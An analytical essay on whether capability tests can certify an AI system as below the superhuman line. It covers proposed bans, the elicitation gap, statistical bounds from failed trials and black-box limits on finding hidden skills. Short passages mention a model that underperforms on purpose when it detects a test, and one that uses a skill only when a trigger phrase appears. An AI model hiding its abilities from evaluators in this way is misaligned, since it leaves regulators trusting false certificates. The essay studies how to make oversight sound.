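# Whether capability evaluations can certify that an AI system is below superhuman level

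## What a certificate of below-superhuman capability would have to show

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Testers give the system tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, score the results, and often compare the scores with those of people who did the same tasks. Since 2025, a number of researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed prohibiting AI systems that match or exceed the best human performance across many tasks. To enforce such a prohibition by testing, a government would need a *certificate*, which is a formal finding, with a stated confidence, that a particular system is below the *superhuman line*. The best human performers set this line, and the law would prohibit any system that performs at or above it.

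In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues for a prohibition of this kind. Aguirre is a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. He considers "human-level AI" too vague a term for governance and replaces it with three properties: autonomy (the system acts without a person directing it), generality (it handles a wide range of tasks and adapts to new ones) and intelligence (it is competent at cognitive tasks). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and existing regulation can deal with it. Aguirre would prohibit systems that combine all three properties, perform essentially all human cognitive tasks "at or above top human expert level" and can learn new ones. He calls such a system full artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reserves "superintelligence" for anything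 beyond it.

Aguirre's scheme would leave a good deal of powerful AI legal, including general systems at human but not superhuman level. Someone would therefore have to distinguish a permitted system from a prohibited one that may be only slightly better. Aguirre relies on caps on computing power as well as tests, and he wants developers to argue affirmatively that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or otherwise demonstrably controllable, before they escape the strictest liability for harm.

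In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute also launched a much shorter text. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for the development of superintelligence to be prohibited until most scientists in the field agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have since signed it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says in the organisers' press release (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026) that the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures first.

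In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States, and, according to Out-Law News's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Neither bill is likely to pass. But MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the American bill would allow prison terms of up to 20 years and the forced dissolution of companies. With such penalties, a court would want to know exactly which systems count as superintelligent.

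### Four choices that fix the line

Before evaluators can test whether a system is below superhuman level, they have to decide exactly what they are testing, which humans to compare it with, on which tasks, and under what conditions.

A certificate would have to specify which humans the system is being compared with. Aguirre argues that there is no such thing as "human level" because people differ enormously in their ability at any given kind of cognitive work. He cites scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which human experts average about 70%. OpenAI's o1 model, from 2024, scored 78%, and its successor o3 scored 88%. Both beat the average expert, but these scores don't show whether either model beat the best one. A threshold set at the typical person would be much lower. Aguirre judged in March 2025 that general-purpose systems had already reached parity with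 typical humans on a wide variety of tasks, so a ban at that level would have covered products then on sale. Choosing "the best humans" doesn't fully settle the comparison either. If it means the best performer on each task separately, the threshold is a composite that no living person matches, as Aguirre acknowledges of his own definition.

Choosing the tasks includes choosing how many, and the number matters. Suppose a law prohibits any system that matches the best humans on at least a share $\phi$ of an agreed list of tasks. A certificate then has to show that the system falls short on more than $1-\phi$ of the list.

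- If the law requires a match on *all* tasks ($\phi = 1$), one solid shortfall clears the system.
- If it requires half of them ($\phi = 0.5$), the tester has to find shortfalls on more than half the list.
- If a fifth is enough ($\phi = 0.2$), the tester has to find them on more than four-fifths.

The actual wordings fall at different points on this scale. The statement's introductory note describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release for the same statement uses "most". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, uses "a broad range of domains or tasks", but Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition with "most domains". The broader the prohibition, the more a certificate has to prove. The narrow wording is also a problem, because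 a system that outdid every scientist alive could pass if it remained poor at following a video.

(The two versions of the American definition also differ on ties. In the summary the system must "match or exceed" human performance; in the wording that Common Dreams quotes it must exceed it. A system exactly level with people is illegal under one and legal under the other.)

The test conditions include the time, tools and cost allowed for both the people and the machine. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions, and a mathematician with a week and a library will set a different baseline from the same mathematician with an hour and a pencil. For the machine, the main condition is how much computation it may use. Aguirre estimates that o3 used between $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations on each question of ARC-AGI, a set of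 abstract puzzles that a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds. Some abilities of such models grow with the computation they use on a problem, so a tester with a smaller budget would have measured a weaker system. The phrase "at or above top human expert level" doesn't specify whether the law should compare the machine with the human at any price, or only at the price of the human's time.

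A certificate also depends on what is tested. Developers rarely deploy a bare model, meaning the trained network alone, which takes in text and puts out text. They put it inside a *harness*, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The same network can be passive without a harness and fairly autonomous with one, and Aguirre warns that it may be hard to build a very general and capable model that nobody can easily make autonomous. Certifying that the bare model is passive is therefore weak evidence about how it would behave in someone else's harness. This matters because Aguirre's criterion requires all three properties together, so a developer could in principle obtain a certificate by proving that any one is missing, and autonomy looks like the easiest to rule out.

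Sanders and Casar's definition addresses this by including any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the prohibited capabilities. That approach seems right, but it means a tester has to certify the system together with every easy modification of it, and nobody can list those modifications in advance.

### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

Suppose a legislature has made all four choices. The evidence is still lopsided, and chess shows why.

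In 1978 Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, lost a match to David Levy, an international master who was strong but nowhere near the world's best. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program, beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by four points to two. The 2006 result shows that Deep Fritz, on that computer and at those time limits, could play at the level of the world champion. Luck or cheating could in principle explain a win, but a longer match or closer supervision would deal with those doubts. A poor test set-up could not explain it, because it can't make a program play better than it is able to.

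A tester in 2006 who knew nothing about chess software might have matched Deep Fritz against Levy with its playing strength turned down, as commercial programs allow, or with a fraction of a second for each move. If Deep Fritz had lost, the result would have looked the same as the one from 1978, even though Chess 4.7 could play no better and Deep Fritz was never allowed to play properly.

The 1978 verdict is believable mostly because of information from outside the match. The programmers wanted to win, had spent years tuning the program, ran it on one of the fastest computers of the day, and understood how it chose its moves. Even so, the verdict covers only that program on that machine, because programs of this type look further ahead and play better on faster hardware.

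The general terms for this are simple. A *lower bound* is a level that a system has shown it can reach; an *upper bound* is a level that evidence shows it cannot exceed. Every success gives a lower bound. A certificate needs an upper bound, and whether evaluations can supply one at all is a matter of dispute. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its best performance, through prompts, tools, further training or a larger computing budget. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance that a test draws out and the best that anyone could draw out. If the test score is $m$, the gap is $g$ and the superhuman line is at $L$, the certificate has to establish that

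$$m + g < L.$$

The tester can measure $m$ directly but not $g$, because measuring $g$ would take the best possible elicitation, and a tester who had that would have no gap left to estimate. Any limit on $g$ must come from other evidence, such as experience with similar models or an understanding of how the system works. If a system is far below the line, as Chess 4.7 was against the world champion of its day, even a very generous guess at $g$ keeps it below. If it is close to the line, a small error in $g$ can change the verdict.

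A certifier can issue a *false clearance*, certifying a system as below the line when it is at or above it, or raise a *false alarm*, refusing a certificate to a system that is below it. With a given test, a stricter pass mark produces fewer false clearances but more false alarms. A false alarm deprives the developer and the public of a useful product, at least until someone brings better evidence. A false clearance allows the release of a system that the law is meant to stop, and many advocates of prohibition think there would be no chance to correct that mistake.

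The evidence required depends on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator who has to prove that a system is over the line needs only good lower bounds on its capability, which enough clean demonstrations can provide, while a developer who has to prove that a system is under the line needs an upper bound. Aguirre's safe harbours put the burden on the developer. I think any prohibition consistent with its own premises has to do the same, since otherwise a system would stay legal merely because nobody had tested it well.

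### How treaty drafters avoid the test

People who have drafted treaty text have mostly chosen not to wait for a test. A draft treaty accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Article II of the treaty defines artificial superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive performance is so far above the human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

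Unlike Aguirre's line, this one is defined by an outcome rather than by a comparison with the best humans. Evaluators could never let a system reach that outcome, so they would have to break it into component skills, test those, and argue about how they combine.

Under the same article, the parties presume that a developer is aiming at superintelligence if it works without authorisation from the treaty's international body and exceeds the treaty's limits on computing operations, so nobody has to show what the resulting system can do. *Article I* of the draft also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, on the stated ground that no one knows when further progress would produce it.

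Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind nearly identical clauses in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. They want an agreement strong enough to stop someone from building superintelligence by accident when the point of no return is unknown. In the version they presented at a 2026 conference, they add that the field cannot reliably predict when systems will develop dangerous capabilities, and that the halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, governments must control its use as well as its training.

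That last argument counts against certificates in general, because a tester can only examine a system that somebody has already built. But the presumption treats a harmless project over the limit exactly like a dangerous one, so adopting it means accepting false alarms in advance. It also offers little to a government that, like Aguirre, wants to keep general systems legal right up to the human level, because such a government has to make a finding about performance.

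### Two negative claims

That finding could take either of two forms.

One possible claim is a ceiling on a rate: *the system cannot do X more often than rate p*. X is a specific act, such as breaking into a particular kind of computer network without help, and p might be one attempt in a thousand. The claim doesn't compare the system with humans. It suits definitions like the treaty drafters', which focus on a particular outcome and the skills that lead to it. The rate has to be low because software can repeat an attempt thousands of times at little cost. The ceiling also has to hold for any prompts, harness and budget a determined user might bring, including ones the tester never tried.

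The other is the comparative claim that the system does worse than the best humans across a domain. This fits Aguirre's criterion and the human-performance half of the American bill. It requires measuring both the system and the people, and both measurements have error. The best performers in a field are few and busy, and the tasks have to be hard enough that not all of them get full marks. An average can also mislead. Aguirre expects AI to be far beyond humans at some abilities and well below them at others, so a system might trail the best chemists over chemistry as a whole and still beat all of them at the one procedure a regulator cares about.

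Neither claim implies the other. A system that is worse than the best human hackers overall may still break into the network one time in fifty, and a system that never breaks in may be the best mathematician in the world. Aguirre's standard for a guarantee on autonomous systems is reasonable to apply to either claim. It requires a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that probability. Testing produces the probability fairly easily, but the reason to believe it has to cover attempts that nobody made during testing.

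## What a run of failed tests proves statistically

### The bound from zero successes

The ceiling on a rate is the simpler of the two negative claims to test. If a system tries 300 times to break into a certain kind of computer network and fails every time, its true success rate $p$ may still be above zero. A system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has about a three-in-four chance of failing 300 times in a row.

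If the attempts are independent, so that one result has no influence on the next, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The tester can reject every value of $p$ for which that chance is below 5%. The largest value left is the 95% upper limit:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

At 95% confidence, 300 failures without a success exclude only success rates above about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand takes 2,995 failures without a success, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about three divided by the number of tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths in their series of operations.

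A run of failed tests puts a statistical upper limit on the system's success rate only for attempts like the ones the tester made. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) restricts such statistical predictions to tasks from the same set, and abilities that no test covers are a separate problem.

The 95% also describes the test, so it doesn't give the probability that a certified system is below the required limit. A system whose true success rate is exactly 1% has a 5% chance of failing 299 times in a row, and a system at 0.1% has a 74% chance. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, 90 at 1% and ten at 0.1%, and the law requires a rate below 1%. Four or five of the 90 will be certified, along with about seven of the ten, so more than a third of the certificates will go to systems that don't meet the requirement.

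How much a run of failed tests should reassure someone depends on what they had reason to believe beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for stating that prior belief openly, because supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. For example, after 300 failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the system's success rate is about 1.0% under the commonly used uniform prior and about 0.64% under the Jeffreys prior, which is also common.

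### Reversing the usual hypothesis

Most statistical tests start from a *null hypothesis* of no effect, for example that a drug doesn't work, and look for data that would be surprising if that were true. Unsurprising data don't show that the drug is useless. Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing* that a researcher who fails to reject the null makes no claim at all. So a tester who reports "no significant evidence of a dangerous capability" has certified nothing, and a smaller test makes that report more likely.

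Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, turn the test round. The tester fixes a safety threshold $p_0$ and has to gather enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that the system's success rate is at or above it. After $n$ independent trials with $k$ successes, the exact test uses the chance that a system sitting right at $p_0$ would have had $k$ successes or fewer:

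$$P = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p_0^{\,i}(1-p_0)^{n-i}.$$

This is the *p-value*, which must be 5% or less for the tester to certify the system. With $k=0$, the formula reduces to the earlier bound for zero successes. For a success-rate threshold of 1%, the tester needs 299 trials if there are no successes, 473 if there is one and 628 if there are two.

With the hypotheses set up this way, the risk of a false clearance is at most 5%. The risk of a false alarm depends on the test's *power*, which here means the chance that a system that deserves a certificate gets one. A system that succeeds on 0.5% of trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of failing all 299. To give it an 80% chance of certification, the tester needs roughly 2,000 trials and has to allow about a dozen successes.

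(Advice on error rates can sound contradictory if the reader loses track of which hypothesis is the null. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) covers experiments on whether an AI system helps people do harm. There the null is that it gives no extra help, so the dangerous mistake is to miss a real effect, and the paper asks for at least 95% power and lenient corrections for multiple testing. It also asks for an equivalence test after a non-significant result, which means showing that the effect lies inside limits fixed beforehand. In Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's arrangement the dangerous mistake is a wrong rejection, so strict corrections protect the public.)

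Thousands of trials take years of computing if each takes a day. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore adapt the sequential probability ratio test, which lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. After each trial, the tester updates a ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under the lower rate divided by their probability under the higher rate. Each failure multiplies the ratio by about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. For a 5% risk of false clearance and a 20% risk of false alarm, the standard rule is to grant the certificate when the ratio reaches 16 and refuse it when the ratio falls to 0.21.

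A system with no successes then passes at trial 307, each success raises the number of failures it needs to pass by about 254, and a success in the first 83 trials ends the test at once. The smallest fixed-size test that meets both error limits needs 473 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report an average saving of up to 40% in trials when the system lacks the capability. A tester can also stop a fixed-size test once the successes exceed the permitted number. *Early Detection of Treatments Side Effect* (2024) proves, for vaccine side effects, that stopping this way does not reduce the test's power.

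The tester has to write down the stopping rule before testing starts. If a system's true success rate is right at the 1% limit, a developer who may repeat a 299-trial test until the system fails every trial has about an even chance of obtaining a certificate within 14 runs.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. The claims may still be true, but the evaluations had too few trials to show it. For example, fifty failed attempts give an upper limit of 5.8% on the success rate, which is too high to support a claim that the rate is below one in a thousand, however well the tester ran the trials.

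### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should move someone's opinion. She compares two hypotheses about how often a model produces harmful output: an elevated rate $p_u$ and an acceptable rate $p_s$, which in her examples is half of $p_u$. If none of $n$ outputs is harmful, the likelihood ratio is

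$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

After the test, the odds of the elevated rate are the prior odds multiplied by $\Lambda_0$, so a value of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest factor by which any single result could change those odds within a given testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the most reassuring result is zero harmful outputs, so $\Lambda_0$ limits how much evidence for safety the test can provide. Re-scoring or re-analyzing the outputs cannot raise that limit.

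The ceiling varies enormously with the rate in question. Kaur's figures for 520 trials, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, work out as follows:

| Elevated rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | A clean result cuts the odds of the elevated rate by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.3 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 1.03 |

At 0.1%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the elevated rate only from 50% to about 43% after 520 trials.

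At a rate of 1%, the same clean result is strong evidence of safety. Kaur calculates that 299 trials keep the probability of wrongly clearing a model, which she calls false certification, below 5%, and that 458 trials shift the odds tenfold. Even one harmful output in 520 favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five on average. At 0.1%, one harmful output is stronger evidence of danger than a clean result is of safety. With 520 trials, the two are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 0.13%. Kaur uses these results to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and her argument is convincing for common kinds of harm.

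The shift a regulator needs depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start at even odds, the shift required under Kaur's rule is a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials at a rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites she reviewed has 2,100 items. A tester limited to 100,000 independent trials cannot achieve even a twofold shift for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. For those rates, Kaur advises regulators to ask for other kinds of evidence instead of bigger benchmarks.

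### From harmful outputs to capabilities

Kaur writes about harmful outputs, such as instructions for a crime, that a model should refuse to give. Her arithmetic also applies to failed attempts at a task if the claim is about the success rate under one stated test procedure. A certificate has to hold for any procedure, and for that claim the number of trials hardly matters. Kaur compares a model that could produce an output under some elicitation procedure with one that could not under any. When the output is rare, a clean result is almost as likely from the capable model as from the incapable one, so $\Lambda$ stays close to 1 whatever $n$ is. In the earlier condition $m + g < L$, more trials reduce the uncertainty about the measured score $m$ but do not affect the elicitation gap $g$.

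Improving the test procedure helps more than extending it. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the procedure draws out the behaviour if the dangerous hypothesis is true, and $q_0$ the chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio for $n$ failed replications is $[(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)]^n$. Suppose a red-teaming campaign, in which experts actively try to provoke the behaviour, has $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$. If one campaign finds nothing, the odds of danger fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 items to produce the same reduction at a rate of 0.1%. If $q_0$ were 0.85 instead, even five failed campaigns would reduce the odds by less than a factor of nine, because the procedure would usually succeed against safe models too.

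Capabilities are the easier case in one respect, because a system that lacks a skill can't display it except by a fluke or a marking error. So $q_0$ should be close to zero, and the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on $q_1$. To measure $q_1$, testers need a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the capability, and they have to record how often their procedure detects it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. A control is feasible for one skill, such as breaking into a particular kind of network, but it is much harder to get for the superhuman line as a whole, because a general system known to be above the line would be illegal.

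Testers can overstate $q_1$ or $n$ in two ways. A model that deliberately performs worse when it detects a test will hide a skill that the reference model showed openly. And if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each building on the reply to the last, the tester should count them as one trial. Anthropic's published figures for its Claude 2 model, which Kaur examines, show how the unit of counting can change a claim. The company reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. These figures give a rate per prompt, but users receive responses, and readers cannot calculate the rate per response from what was published.

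### A system a few points below the best humans

For the comparative claim, a tester has to tell two substantial scores apart. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool, so that a system's score is only an estimate of how it would do on the whole pool. For yes-or-no scoring and a human score that the tester knows exactly, his sample-size formula, in a one-sided version, becomes

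$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\, p(1-p)}{\delta^2},$$

where $p$ is the system's true score and $\delta$ is its distance below the humans. For 95% confidence $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, and for 80% power $z_\beta$ is 0.842.

If the best humans score 80% and the system truly scores 75%, the formula gives about 460 independent tasks. If the humans score 77% instead, a two-point gap, it gives about 2,900. The number of tasks grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the tasks needed. A coding test such as HumanEval, with 164 problems, could reliably certify only a system that scores at least eight points below the best humans. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says more generally that confidence in arguments from inability should fall as test results approach the threshold.

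In practice the tester also has to measure the human score, and that measurement has its own error. For separate sets of tasks, Miller adds the squares of the two standard errors, the usual measure of sampling error in a score. If the people attempt as many tasks as the system does, the number required rises from 460 to about 860 for each side. If the experts attempt fewer than about 400 tasks, the error in their score alone is too large to detect a five-point gap with 80% power, however many tasks the system attempts.

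Correlation between tasks further increases the number of tasks required. Test-writers often produce tasks in families, such as several questions about one passage, and a system that can do one task in a family tends to be able to do the rest. The standard correction, which Kaur uses, multiplies the required number by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ here is the size of a family and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. For families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, this factor is 3.4.

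| Conditions (95% confidence, 80% power) | Humans 80%, system 75% | Humans 77%, system 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Human score known exactly, independent tasks | 460 | 2,900 |
| Human score measured on equally many separate tasks | 860 | 5,600 |
| Human score known exactly, families of 25 | 1,600 | 9,900 |
| Human score measured, families of 25 | 2,900 | 19,000 |

Real tests can be worse than this. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so the questions provided about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

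Giving people and the AI system the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. If both tend to fail on the same tasks, comparing their results task by task cancels out much of the luck in which tasks were chosen. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the number needed falls from 860 to about 430. With a correlation of 0.2, it falls only to about 690, and the lower correlation may be more realistic because people and AI systems often find different things hard.

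Repeating each question helps less, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers but not the luck in the choice of questions. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, randomness in the answers can make the same model's scores on two runs differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. In Miller's worked example, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, asking it four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

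Choosing the best humans by their test scores also tends to overstate their ability. Suppose ten experts, all with a true score of 80%, each answer a different random set of 200 questions. The top score will average about 84% through luck alone. A regulator who uses that score as the superhuman line will set it four points too high, and a system with a true score of 82% will appear to be below the best human when it is actually above. To avoid this, the tester can pick the top performers on one set of tasks and measure them on another. All these calculations assume that the tasks are sound and the marking is correct, which is often untrue of published benchmarks.

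### Combining results across abilities

A prohibition that covers many abilities needs many tests, and the way to combine them depends on what the certificate has to say.

Suppose a system must be below the best humans on every one of 20 abilities to be certified. The tester can run each test at the usual 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. A system that matches or exceeds the best humans on one ability can be certified only if that ability's test wrongly places it below them, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) applies the same logic to drugs, requiring no adjustment for false positives when a drug has to succeed on all of several measures.

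Requiring a significant result on every test leads to more false alarms, in which a system that deserves its certificate doesn't get one. The FDA gives the example of a trial with 80% power on each of two independent measures, which has only a 64% chance of success on both. With 20 independent tests of 90% power each, a deserving system will be certified about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). To raise that to 80%, each test needs almost 99% power. At a five-point gap, this takes about 1,160 tasks per ability, or some 23,000 in all, even if the human scores are known exactly. Positive correlation between the tests would reduce the problem. The FDA doesn't allow drug trials to compensate by relaxing the 5% level, because each measure is there for a reason.

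If a certificate requires only one shortfall, testing several properties and choosing the weakest result raises the risk of false clearance. Under Aguirre's criterion, a system is legal if it lacks any one of autonomy, generality and intelligence. If the developer names the property before testing, a single test with a 5% false-clearance rate is enough. If the developer tests all three and then picks whichever looks weakest, the probability of clearing a system that has all three rises to 14%, assuming the tests are independent. Under a law that prohibits only systems that match humans on all of 20 abilities, the same practice would clear a fully superhuman system 64% of the time, again assuming independence.

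Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two standard corrections for testing several capabilities at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of Aguirre's three properties would have to pass at 1.67%, which takes about 40% more tasks for the same power. The Simes correction sorts the p-values in ascending order and compares them with 1.67%, 3.33% and 5%. If any p-value is at or below its limit, the tester may conclude that at least one property is missing, which would be enough for Aguirre's purpose even if the test doesn't necessarily show which one. The Simes method is never stricter than Bonferroni, but it relies on the tests being independent or positively correlated in a suitable way.

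A law that prohibits matching humans on half the abilities falls between these cases. For 20 abilities, the certificate has to show shortfalls on at least 11, and the developer need not say in advance which ones. Hemerik describes methods for this situation that give a lower limit on the number of real effects (here, shortfalls) in any group of tests, and that stay valid when the analyst chooses the group after seeing the data. In a simple version based on Bonferroni, at least 11 of the 20 p-values have to be 0.5% or less, which is a tenth of the usual 5% threshold.

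## Abilities that no test covers

Test results support statistical conclusions only about the pool of tasks the test was drawn from, however many tasks the tester runs. A regulator who wants a certificate for chemistry needs it to cover every problem a chemist might meet, and nobody will ever test more than a tiny fraction of those.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) works out when results on some tasks support a claim about the rest. The tasks belong to a *task family*, which may be infinite. Each task consists of a distribution of questions and a judge that marks the answers, so every model has a distribution of marks on every task. A capability is any quantity that depends only on those distributions across the family, such as the average error on each task or the error on the worst one. The tester may ask any questions, including ones from outside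 the family, but can't look inside the model (a *black-box* test). The test succeeds if, for every model in a stated class, the tester's estimate falls within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$.

One example is addition. Each task is to add a pair of numbers, and the judge checks the sum. There are $10^{20}$ pairs of whole numbers with up to ten digits. Certifying that a system gets 99.9% of these pairs right is a very different problem from certifying that it gets all of them right.

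### Average performance

To test the 99.9% claim, the tester draws pairs of numbers at random and counts the system's errors. The number of tests needed again grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. It doesn't depend on how many pairs exist or on what method the system uses to add, even if nobody understands that method.

The tester needs more tests when the claim covers several sources of problems, such as tax returns, astronomy and school exams, and the tester has to know the average error on each. Wu and colleagues prove that if $m$ sources have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow at least in proportion to $m/\varepsilon^2$. Asking only about the worst source doesn't lower this bound, because the tester doesn't know in advance which one it is.

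If the sources overlap, one answer can count towards several of them. Suppose 100 schools each set exams from their own half of a shared question bank. The tester draws questions from the whole bank. For any one school, the tester gives a result double weight if the question is in that school's half and ignores it otherwise. In general, the number of tests needed is at most of the order of

$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

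where $V$ measures how far the worst-fitting source is from the best common pool. For the schools $V$ is at most 1, so, leaving constants aside, pooled testing takes about a fiftieth of the tests that 100 separate exercises would take. The logarithm of $m$ has to stay, as Wu and colleagues also prove.

So a tester can certify average performance, provided the law names the distribution or distributions it means.

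### Every case at once

One line of code could make a program that otherwise adds correctly fail whenever the first number is 4,071,152,233. The program would then fail on $10^{10}$ of the $10^{20}$ pairs, and a billion random tests would have only about a 10% chance of including one of them. A tester could rightly certify that its average accuracy is almost perfect, but not that it adds every pair correctly.

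Wu and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They consider yes-or-no functions of $n$ bits that a circuit of limited size can compute, where an output of 1 marks a failure. The tester must estimate the number of failing inputs to within $M$. In the proof, a fair coin toss decides whether the function never fails or fails on a randomly placed block of $2M+1$ consecutive inputs. If the block exists, a tester with $T$ queries hits it with probability at most $T(2M+1)/2^n$, which the theorem assumes is at most 1/4. So whichever way the coin lands, the tester sees no failures with probability at least 3/4. Any estimate the tester then reports is off by more than $M$ in at least one of the two cases, so the chance of error is at least 3/8.

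Choosing the queries at random doesn't help, and neither does knowing that the system is simple, since a system needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies in the block. For inputs of 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text) and $M = 500$, this argument implies that a tester needs at least about $3 \times 10^{26}$ queries.

An exception arises when the tester knows something about how the system works. Suppose the tester knows that the system computes a parity, meaning whether the number of 1s in some fixed set of positions is odd. If it uses the wrong set, it gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests miss the fault about once in a million. A tester who knew that a system adds column by column would only have to check the 200 cases that can arise in one column (ten digits by ten, with or without a carry) and that the system treats every column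 alike. Black-box testing alone doesn't provide that kind of knowledge.

### From hidden errors to hidden competence

The theorem is about errors that a tester misses, but a certificate has to rule out missed competence. Wu and colleagues don't discuss that case, but their proof only counts marked inputs, and the mark can stand for success as easily as for failure. By the same reasoning, no feasible number of black-box tests can show that a system fails at everything, because it might still succeed on one small block of inputs that the tests missed.

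The argument that tests can miss a hidden skill is somewhat weaker than the argument that they can miss a hidden fault. Adding a fault takes two comparisons, but a skill has to exist somewhere in the system, either as the machinery to solve the problems or as a stored list of answers. A very small model has little room for either, but a large general model might already have the skill and use it only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Also, a skill that works on only one in ten billion inputs is useless to anyone who doesn't know which inputs those are.

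How much this matters depends on which negative claim the law requires. A pocket of ability that small doesn't affect a comparison with the best humans *on average* over a stated range of problems. But a ceiling on a success rate has to hold for every prompt, including the worst case, and black-box tests can't establish that without some assumption about the system.

### Is certification undecidable?

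*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes the stronger claim that no computable procedure can certify AGI without either errors or omissions. The paper defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, transfer between tasks and autonomy, all relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a performance measure and a resource budget. It then applies Rice's theorem (1953), which covers properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. Whether a system is not AGI is the same question with the answers swapped, so the argument would also count against a certificate that a system is not AGI.

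But a regulator doesn't need a procedure that is right about every possible program. It has one program to assess, may refuse a certificate in doubtful cases, and accepts a stated risk of error. A rule that certified pocket calculators and refused everything else would be computable and would never clear a superhuman system, but it would also refuse many systems that are below that level. Rice's theorem doesn't determine how much a regulator can improve on this rule.

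The proof also seems to have a gap. Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. An agent with a fixed number of computing steps can read only a finite amount of input and give a finite number of responses, so a certifier could in principle check every case. Majumdar's theorem might still hold for budgets that grow with the task, but that needs a further argument, and the paper applies Rice's theorem directly.

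*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes a similar argument about safety and accepts both limits on the result: an exhaustive search can settle a question about one fixed, finite system, and for probabilistic methods the theorem rules out only exact guarantees. The search may be infeasible in practice. Chess is finite, for example, but no computer can go through all of its roughly $10^{44}$ positions.

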